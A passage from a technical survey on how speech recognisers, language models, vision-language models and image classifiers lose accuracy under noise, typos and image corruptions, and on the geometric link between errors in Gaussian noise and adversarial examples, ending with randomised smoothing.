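At 10 dB, Parakeet makes about 12% more errors than in near silence. At 0 dB it makes 2.5 times as many, and at −5 dB more than six times as many. The two models are almost equally accurate down to 0 dB, so a test that stopped there would miss most of the difference between them.

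Audiobooks in English are an easy case. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tests versions of Whisper on Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages. On one of them, the smallest version, trained further on clean recordings, had a word error rate (WER) of 60.4% without noise, 101.5% at 0 dB and 148.9% at −10 dB. WER can exceed 100% only if the program adds words that nobody said. At −20 dB it fell to 121.8% even though the audio was far worse, so differences between scores in this range are a poor measure of how much speech a program recognized. Training on noisy speech lowered the WER at 0 dB to 90.9% but raised it on clean speech to 65.1%. The noise-trained version was better at 5 dB and below, and worse at 10 dB and above.

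In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), the speech recognisers Whisper and Parakeet recognised more words than human listeners did in every setting. In the same experiments, speech enhancement, in which another program removes noise before recognition, made both models less accurate, just as removing noise from images had raised ResNet-50's mean corruption error. The suggested explanation is that the models' training data contained plenty of noisy audio but few of the artefacts that enhancement leaves behind. This can't fully explain the result, because enhancement also made recognition worse for the human listeners. Enhancement may remove some of the speech along with the noise.

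The WER is only an indirect measure for systems that answer questions or carry out tasks from speech. Such a system can be a cascade, in which a recogniser transcribes the speech and a language model processes the transcript, or a single model that takes in the sound directly. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares the two designs with several people talking in the background. In classifying sentences as positive or negative, Google's Gemini, a single model, was 90.4% accurate without noise, 2 points ahead of a cascade built on Whisper. At 0 dB, Gemini's accuracy fell to 80.2%, while the cascade's fell by only 2.6 points, leaving it 5.6 points ahead. Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio probably helped, so the result may owe more to the recogniser than to the cascade design.

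### Typing errors and tokens

Researchers usually define the strength of text noise as the share of words they alter. A program picks, say, 10% of the words and makes one small edit in each. It may swap two neighbouring letters, delete or insert a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

A small edit can change a language model's input a lot because the model receives *tokens* instead of letters. Tokens are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that contains most common words whole. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. The word "problem" is usually a single token, but "porblem" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer might cut it into "por", "ble" and "m". Swapping two letters therefore replaces one familiar token with several that have nothing to do with its meaning, whereas weak noise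 in a photograph changes each pixel value only slightly.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered 10% of the words in four tests: yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physics (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The table gives average accuracy over the four tests, in percent:

| Model | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
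|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Swaps reduced accuracy most on maths. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 56.9% on GSM8K, but only from 87.8% to 81.2% on BoolQ. When Zhu and colleagues altered 30% of the words, the average accuracy of the four smaller, openly available models dropped from 74% to below 40%.

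Part of the loss in maths is unavoidable, because the program also edits numbers. If "47 apples" becomes "74 apples", the correct answer changes, but the researchers still score the model against the old one, so even a perfect reader would fail. Such an edit is not a corruption in the sense used for images. Among problems that the models had solved without noise, Zhu and colleagues found that swapped letters made the answer wrong in 77% of cases when an edit hit a number and in 33% when none did. The 33% is the fairer measure of robustness, and it is still a large loss.

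The size of the loss also depends heavily on the set-up. With keyboard slips in 10% of words, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points in the main experiment, from 69.8% to 51.8%. It fell by about 5 points in a second experiment in the same paper, on 500 problems, and by 38 points in a third, on 100 problems. The experiments used different samples and prompts, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap, so relying on any single figure would be unwise.

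Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided the problem with numbers by leaving digits and number words unchanged. They also tried to make the errors realistic. Their program, MulTypo, makes errors more often in long words. When it replaces a letter, it uses a neighbouring key on that language's keyboard, and it swaps only letters typed with different hands. English speakers judged an average of 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard layout.

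The loss was much smaller with these errors. With typos in 10% of the words, the largest Gemma 3 model tested lost 3.7% of its average score across the tasks, and the smallest lost 9.9%. Size did not help in the Qwen3 family, where the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7% and the middle one lost 8.2%.

The kind of typo mattered more as typos became more frequent. When Zhao and colleagues altered 70% of the words in a set of maths problems, a small Gemma model solved 38.8% of them with MulTypo errors but only 12.0% with random ones. They suggest that the models' training text already contained realistic typos. If so, these typos are like ImageNet-C's corruptions, which already appear in web photographs. But the evidence is mixed, because the model solved only 16.4% of the problems with real human edits taken from Wikipedia's editing history. Some of these edits replaced a word with one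 of a different meaning, which may account for the low score.

The effect of typos also depended on the language. With typos in 10% of the words, Gemma's score fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but rose slightly in English. An average over English tests alone would therefore overstate robustness to typos.

### Larger models and models that reason

Larger and newer models are still sensitive to damaged words. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of word damage, including typos, split words and merged words, on six multiple-choice tests. With the most harmful kind for each test, accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Among open models, Qwen3 lost 9.3 points with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and 7.5 with 32 billion, so making the model eight times larger reduced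 the loss by less than 2 points. These figures overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors because they come from the most harmful kind of damage. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%.

An average loss can hide changes in both directions, since a reworded question can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of a model's results into two parts. For question $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of altered versions that the model answers correctly, and let $\bar p$ be the average of all the $p_i$. Then

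$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\text{Var}(p_i)+\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

The first term on the right comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the model sometimes getting the same question right and sometimes wrong. In an invented example, a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right half the time. Its accuracy is 85%, the total variance is 0.1275, and the second term is $0.1\times0.25=0.025$, or about 20% of the total. In the real tests, the second term's share reached as much as half for some models. The wording changes in those tests go beyond typos, and any randomness in a model's answers would also add to the share.

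In two studies, models lost more accuracy to typos when they reasoned at length before answering, even though reasoning could give them a chance to correct the errors. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard slips with reasoning on and 9.3 with it off. But they used only 100 questions per test, and the 5.7-point gap between the two noisy scores is only about two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tests whether models can identify what a user wants, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 25.9 points to typos, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, lost 1.3. This test used a single random set of typos, and the two models differ in more than their reasoning.

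Reasoning can also help. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every visible one, a method meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. Qwen3-30B then solved 57.5% of the GSM8K problems with its reasoning mode on and 43.4% with it off, compared with 95.6% and 94.1% on clean text. Telling the model to remove the extra characters first raised the scores to 72.8% and 66.0%. This damage is easier to notice than an occasional typo, and it leaves all of the original text in place. Reasoning may well help when the model can reconstruct the text, but nobody has shown that it generally reduces the damage from ordinary typing errors.

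### Why typos do damage, and why repair often fails

Zhu and colleagues argue that broken-up words, not longer prompts, cause most of the loss. When they added filler such as "um" to the problems, the average prompt grew from 59 to 63 tokens, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.6%. Fillers may not always be this harmless, since *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that inserting them lowers accuracy for most of the five models it tests.

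Breaking up words does not by itself cause a large loss of accuracy, at least in big models. Zhuo and colleagues broke up every word in clean GSM8K problems by feeding them to models one character at a time. Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, although the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with the errors that scanning software makes, such as confusing letters that look alike. These errors broke up more words than swapped letters did, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama still scored 91% on GSM8K, compared with 79% with swapped letters and 95% on clean text. They revised their explanation to say that the fragments must also be unfamiliar to cause a large loss. That is plausible, but they judged familiarity partly by the results it is supposed to explain.

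Damaged words also received an unusually large share of *attention*, the weights that set how much each token influences the processing of the others. Restoring the attention pattern from the clean text while leaving the damaged tokens in place made accuracy worse in three of four models. Restoring both the attention pattern and the tokens recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. The misplaced attention therefore doesn't seem to be a separate fault that developers could fix on its own.

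As with images and speech, cleaning up the input first is unreliable. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the loss from keyboard slips on BoolQ, but it made the results worse for swapped letters, where it often chose a real but incorrect word. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked to correct the text itself, its accuracy on the same test fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Spell-checkers also can't correct mistyped numbers, since "74" is as valid as "47".

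### VLM-RobustBench

A *vision-language model* takes an image together with a question and answers in words. *VLM-RobustBench*, by Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, applies ImageNet-C's approach to eleven such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Of the benchmark's 49 types of change, 42 come in three severities and 7 are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects.

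The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each family lost on MMBench, averaged over its models that answer without reasoning first:

| Change to the image | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic distortion, high | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur, high | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Shot noise, high | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
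| Glass blur, low | 7.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Glass blur, high | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

Upsampling, which enlarges the image by filling in new pixels, did the most harm in every model family. Elastic distortion did almost as much. Strong JPEG compression lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 by less than 1 point. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models tolerate changes in colour and grain but not changes in shape and position. The models' image networks cut each picture into small patches, and a distortion that moves edges across the patch borders may disturb them more. Saxena and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

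Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. The benchmark counts these losses as robustness failures, but both changes can alter the correct answer. Inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about the colour of a car, and turning the picture upside down changes which object is on top. As with swapped digits, even a perfect observer would lose some points.

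The researchers conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This is true across different types of change, as expected, because the three severity levels have no common scale across types. Mild glass blur, for example, did more harm than strong JPEG compression. Within a single type, severity predicted the loss fairly well on MMBench. The rank correlation between the two was 0.71, and the loss failed to rise steadily with severity in 30% of cases, compared with about 83% if the order were random. On MMMU-Pro the correlation was only 0.34, but most losses there were so small that chance could easily change their order.

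Glass blur is the clear exception, because its mildest setting did more harm than its strongest in all four families. This could be because the corruption program shuffles nearby pixels and smooths the result, but the published settings increase only the smoothing, which may partly hide the shuffling.

Model size made little difference. On MMBench, the average loss was 0.4 points smaller with a tenfold increase in parameters in the Qwen3-VL family and 1.4 points smaller in InternVL3.5, though each trend rests on three models. In a much smaller test, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) found that models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters each lost 3 points to blur. Model family mattered more than size for some corruptions, as the shot noise row shows.

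### When the question gives away the answer

A vision-language model can sometimes choose the right answer without seeing the picture, which cannot happen in ImageNet classification except by a lucky guess. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images. They call the loss the *visual gain*, and divide the damage from each corruption by it:

$$\text{VG}=\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{no image}},\qquad \text{RCE}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{VG}}.$$

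RCE stands for relative corruption error. At 100%, the damaged picture is as useless as no picture.

The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a model can lose most of this gain on MMMU-Pro and still seem robust. Strong zoom blur lowered scores by about 12 points on MMBench and 9 on MMMU-Pro, but it removed 25% of the visual gain on MMBench and 78% on MMMU-Pro.

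The smallest Qwen3-VL model scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with pictures and about 24.4% without them, so the pictures added only about 7 points. Its average score over all the corruptions was slightly higher than its score on clean images, but this doesn't show that the model is robust, because it barely used the pictures.

The same problem complicates the comparison with reasoning models. The reasoning version of this model scored 43.5% on the clean pictures, 12 points more, and lost an average of 2.5 points under corruption. It may have made better use of the pictures and so had more accuracy to lose. On MMBench, where the pictures matter more, reasoning made no consistent difference to the loss. The smaller reasoning model lost an average of 1.8 points, compared with about 1.9 for the model of the same size without reasoning, and the larger one lost 3.0, compared with about 2.5.

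### How far an edit moves the embedding

Researchers can avoid the question's influence by measuring how the image's features change. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* for six networks from two families, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. Each network's final features form an *embedding*, which other programs can use for tasks such as classification. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 puts them all on the surface of a sphere.

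Liu and colleagues applied an edit, such as JPEG compression, at five strengths and compared the resulting embeddings with each other and with the original. Their cosine measure uses the widest angle $\theta$ between any two of them:

$$R_{\cos}=\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}.$$

The preferred measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. Both it and the cosine measure are 0 if the edit changes nothing, but they differ when the embeddings spread in several directions. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle are 120° apart, which gives a cosine measure of 0.75 but a DivergenceRadius of 1, the maximum. For two embeddings, the radius is $\sin(\theta/2)$.

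On ImageNet photographs, JPEG compression gave an average radius of 0.038 for a DINOv2 network and 0.084 for a CLIP network of the same size. Two embeddings about 4° apart would have the first radius, and two about 10° apart would have the second. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. The embeddings of larger networks moved less in the DINOv2 family but generally more in the CLIP family, so network size again did not reliably predict how far embeddings moved.

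Liu and colleagues found that movement did predict lost accuracy when they used one CLIP network and one DINOv2 network as classifiers, on ImageNet and on a collection of food photographs. Across the nine edits, the correlation between the average radius and the average loss of accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94. On ImageNet, for instance, CLIP lost 9.4 points to glass blur, 8.3 to defocus blur and only 1.1 to a change in contrast. The edits were fairly mild. The strongest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.10, between the two mildest settings in ImageNet-C.

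These correlations compare different edits within one network, so they do not establish that a network whose embeddings move less is more accurate than another. Liu and colleagues' attempt to improve CLIP shows how misleading it could be to compare networks this way. They trained the network further so that compressed and original images would get similar embeddings. A second term in the training objective kept the embeddings of unedited images close to their old positions. With equal weight on both terms, the radius under JPEG compression fell from about 0.08 to 0.06, and accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs was 68.0%, down slightly from 68.4%. Without the second term, the radius fell to 0.01, but the embeddings no longer distinguished different kinds of object, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

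## Errors in Gaussian noise and adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a model gets it wrong. Many researchers found such examples puzzling because the same networks label ordinary photographs very accurately. Ford and colleagues argue that we should expect them. Networks make some errors on images with random Gaussian noise, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, even a low rate of such errors suggests that one lies very near the clean image.

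Their argument starts from the *error set* $E$, which contains every image the classifier mislabels. A noisy copy of a dog photograph belongs to $E$ if the classifier doesn't label it a dog. Average-case accuracy under noise depends on how much of the space around a photograph $E$ fills, and worst-case accuracy depends on how close $E$ is to the photograph. We can't infer one from the other without knowing something about the shape of $E$.

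### The half-space formula

The set $E$ has its simplest shape for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The border between the labels is flat, so $E$ is a *half-space*, meaning everything on the far side of that border.

Take a clean image $x_0$ at distance $d$ from the border, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ pixel values. Most of this noise moves the image parallel to the border, which does no harm. Only the part that points straight at the border matters. That part is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is itself Gaussian, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ however many pixels there are. The noisy copy is an error if this part is larger than $d$. The error rate $\mu$ is therefore

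$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(\sigma z>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The inverse $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative when $\mu$ is below one half, so $d$ comes out positive.

Ford and colleagues give an example with an error rate of 1% and $\sigma=0.1$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23 from the image. The noisy copies are much further away, typically at distance $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because the squared length of the noise is a sum of $n$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so this distance is 5.54. An attacker can thus cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller than the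 random noise that causes one in 1% of cases. Spread evenly over the values, the change of 0.23 would move each one by about 0.004, roughly one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

In three dimensions, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has a typical length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. For an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide, which has 150,528 values, the typical length is 38.8, about 167 times that distance. The gap grows with dimension because each additional pixel makes the noise longer, while the part that points at the border stays the same size. Nearly all of the noise's length is therefore in harmless directions, whereas an attacker who knows the harmful direction can put the whole perturbation there.

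The distance also grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate in noise with $\sigma=0.1$ | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate in Gaussian noise ten-million-fold, from 1% to one in a billion, increases the distance to the nearest error by less than a factor of three. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very strong noise ($\sigma=0.6$), the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. They found that changes smaller than 5 can be almost imperceptible on ImageNet photographs.

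### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so the half-space formula need not hold for them. But the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for an error set of any shape. In the original isoperimetric inequality, the circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability. Of all sets that contain a given share of the noise, a half-space gains the least probability when each is expanded by a distance $\varepsilon$ in every direction.

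Write $x$ for a random noisy copy of $x_0$, $\mu$ for the share of noisy copies that are errors, and $d(x,E)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. Then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\varepsilon/\sigma\big).$$

When $\mu$ is below one half, setting $\varepsilon=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ makes the right-hand side $\Phi(0)$, or one half. At least half of the noisy copies are then within that distance of an error, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, and exactly that if the errors form a half-space. (If half or more of the copies are errors, the median is 0.) For any classifier with a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$, regardless of its architecture or training, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23 of them.

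Earlier theorems of this kind needed artificial data, because the proof requires knowing the distribution exactly. For example, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound between the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error on a simple high-dimensional dataset. Ford and colleagues can apply the theorem to real images because the distribution of Gaussian noise around one photograph is known exactly, while the distribution of real photographs is not.

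The theorem bounds the distance to an error from the noisy images, not from the clean image. A classifier could be right about everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong about everything beyond. With $\sigma=0.1$, the length of the noise is usually close to 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 only about 1% of the time. This classifier's error rate is then about 1%, and a typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23. Yet the clean photograph has no adversarial example closer than 5.71. Real networks surely don't look like this, but the theorem doesn't exclude it, so the claim about clean images rests on experiments.

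### How closely real networks fit

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level $\sigma$ at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes the image in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's loss, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. For a linear classifier, the distance from the original image to the nearest error would be 2.33 times $\sigma$. The networks included ordinary ones, ones trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone *adversarial training*, which is training on images altered by an attack.

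Most results were close to the linear prediction, so the adversarial examples were about as near as expected from the errors in noise. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

The predicted and measured distances agree less closely for single images. Each point in the comparison is the median of 50 images, which hides much of the variation. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the predicted distance was 0.081, and the attack found an error at 0.159. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" was at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than the predicted distance to a "poodle". The attack can also miss closer errors, so the measured distances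 are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error.

To compare networks with the theorem, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and measured the median distance from a copy to the nearest error they could find. In all five networks, this distance was close to the largest value the theorem allows. Errors can therefore be moved much further from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise, which is hard. Even a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with $\sigma=0.1$ had an error rate of at least 0.1% in the same noise on about 40% of test images.

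MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is the exception. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes to each pixel but did worse than an ordinary network in random noise. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. In pepper noise, which blackens scattered pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The digits are almost purely black and white, and the network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes small changes, but a change large enough to cross the threshold flips the pixel completely, and strong random noise causes many such flips. The errors start abruptly beyond a certain distance, and the region they occupy looks nothing like a half-space.

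### Noise as a test for failed defences

The link also gives researchers a quick check on defences against attack. Attacks such as PGD need the model's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Several published defences processed the image before classification, for instance by compressing it, reducing its number of colours, or resizing it at random. Other researchers later showed that these defences appeared to work only because they made the gradient useless to the attack, and that a better search still found the errors.

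A defence that works by disrupting an attack's gradient can't interfere with a noise test, because the test needs no gradient. Ford and colleagues tested such defences for ImageNet in Gaussian noise, and none improved accuracy. The developers could have run the same test before publishing. The test is also far easier than measuring worst-case robustness exactly, which requires solving an NP-hard problem for every test image. In the conference version of their paper, Ford and colleagues propose error on noisy images as a practical measure for all new defences.

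The noise test is more useful for flagging a possible problem than for deciding whether a defence works. The MNIST network would fail it, although the network withstands small changes. A defence could also pass because its developers trained it on noise, yet still be fooled by an attack slightly larger than the size given by the half-space formula.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

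If errors in noise and adversarial examples are parts of the same error set, then training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10-C, where adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, although accuracy fell on fog and contrast. Other researchers tested the same idea and concluded the opposite.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They measured robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, for ten common changes such as noise, blur, rotation and loss of contrast. An ordinary network averaged 0.85, and four adversarially trained networks averaged 0.84 or 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that adversarial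 robustness and robustness to common changes are independent.

Their separate scores don't support that conclusion:

| Change to the image | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

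Adversarial training had large effects that happened to cancel out. If the two kinds of robustness were independent, we would expect every row to stay about the same. The geometric argument concerns Gaussian noise, where the score rose in all four networks, as predicted.

The reverse experiment is harder to reconcile with Ford and colleagues' argument. Laugros and colleagues trained another network on all ten common changes, including Gaussian noise. Its noise score rose to 0.96, but it was as easy to attack as the ordinary network. A simple one-step attack left both with a score of 0.02 when the attacker had access to the network.

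The attacks in this experiment may have been too strong to show an improvement. The smallest changed every pixel value by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, that change has a length of about 1.9, and the largest attack was ten times longer. The half-space formula puts the nearest error at distance 0.60 even for a network that makes one error in a billion at $\sigma=0.1$. Training on noise could therefore have doubled the distance to the nearest error without changing the score.

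Weaker attacks do show a gain. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with changes of length 0.12, and separately with changes of at most 0.001 to each pixel value. These are accuracies in percent:

| Network | Clean images | Attack of length 0.12 | Attack of 0.001 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
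| Ordinary | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Noise training raised accuracy under attack by 8 to 10 points without lowering accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training helped much more against the attacks, making them almost harmless, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by nearly 15 points.

Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced average accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 39.2% to 29.1% for ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for the larger ResNet-152. They also note that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported an apparent success with a defence that other researchers later found did not make networks more robust to attack.

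The adversarially trained ResNet-50 probably does worse on ImageNet-C largely because it is less accurate in general. It kept 48% of its clean accuracy under corruption, and the ordinary network kept 52%. But the prediction about noise still fails. Rusak and colleagues also report averages without the three noise corruptions, from which we can work out the accuracy on noise alone. Adversarial training lowered it from about 27% to between 17% and 18%, a larger proportional loss than on clean images. (Rusak and colleagues used the released JPEG files, so the images were compressed after the noise was added.) The lower accuracy on noise is consistent with the isoperimetric inequality, because adversarial training moves errors away from clean images, and the theorem is about distances from noisy ones.

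The strength of the attack used in training turns out to matter a great deal. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies took existing networks whose developers had chosen the attack budget to get good results under attack. They varied the budget themselves and looked for the best result under corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 had these accuracies, in percent:

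| Training | Largest change in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 74.6 |
| Adversarial, change per pixel value | 1/255 | 82.7 |
| Adversarial, change per pixel value | 8/255 | 73.8 |
| Adversarial, total length | 0.1 | 83.4 |

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually allows perturbations of up to 8/255. This makes a network more resistant to attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean images so much that accuracy on corrupted images falls too. With a limit of 1/255, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. Kireev and colleagues chose the limit using the test corruptions, which could make the method look better than it is, but they report the same results when they chose it using separate corruptions.

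The benefit nearly vanished on larger photographs. With 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy under corruption rose from 47.5% to 48.4% at best. This result looks like the better guide to practical use, since CIFAR-10's tiny images are an unusually easy setting for adversarial training. Still, tuning the budget avoided the large losses that Rusak and colleagues had found.

It is surprising that training on such small attacks helps, because the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C change an image by about ten times the length that the attacker could use in training. Kireev and colleagues suggest an explanation by comparing this with training on Gaussian noise. Noise with a fixed $\sigma$ almost always has a length near $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so the noisy training images lie near the surface of a sphere around each photograph, with almost none inside it. When they added noise with $\sigma=0.05$ to every training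 image, the network's loss was lowest near that noise level and higher for weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training instead uses the worst point found within a small ball around each photograph. Moving the border away from that point seems to move it away in many other directions too, which is also how Ford and colleagues explain the gains in accuracy under noise.

Training data may also limit the link between errors in Gaussian noise and adversarial examples. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained a network to tell whether a computer-drawn curve crosses itself, a task for which a program can generate any number of correctly labelled drawings. After training on 66 million drawings, each 60 pixels wide, the network was 98.75% accurate, but an attack of length 0.15 reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. When they added Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.08$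 to the training drawings, accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%.

That is a far bigger effect than any reported here for photographs, and the half-space formula suggests why. At $\sigma=0.08$, an image is safe from an attack of length 0.15 if fewer than 3% of its noisy copies are misclassified. A network with so much data and such clear labels can probably manage this for most drawings. The requirement becomes much stricter as images grow. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width of the drawings, they also doubled the attack length to 0.30 to keep the change per pixel the same, and accuracy fell to 88.52%. If the noise stays at $\sigma=0.08$, the formula then requires fewer than one error in about 11,000 noisy copies. Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to keep working as images get larger.

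They also offer a different explanation of adversarial examples. When the attacker could alter only the shape of the curve, so that every result was a drawing the program could have produced, the network was still 94.8% accurate under the most effective attack. Attacks on the pixels succeeded by creating images unlike anything in the training data. On this account, noise training works because it trains the network on images that surround the drawings. This is compatible with the geometric argument, which describes where the errors are but not why the network makes them.

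### Randomised smoothing

The same geometry can turn accuracy under Gaussian noise into a guarantee against small attacks. Rusak and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues (2019) with proving that noise can serve as a defence in this way. The method, *randomised smoothing*, leaves the network $f$ unchanged. The program makes many copies of a photograph, adds different Gaussian noise to each, has $f$ classify them, and returns the most common label. This majority vote is denoted $g$.

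Suppose $f$ answers "dog" for a share $p$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who adds a change $\delta$ to the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new cloud largely overlaps the old one, so most copies could have come from either, and $p$ can't fall far. The fall is greatest when the images that $f$ calls "dog" form a half-space and the attacker pushes straight at its border. In that case the share drops to

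$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

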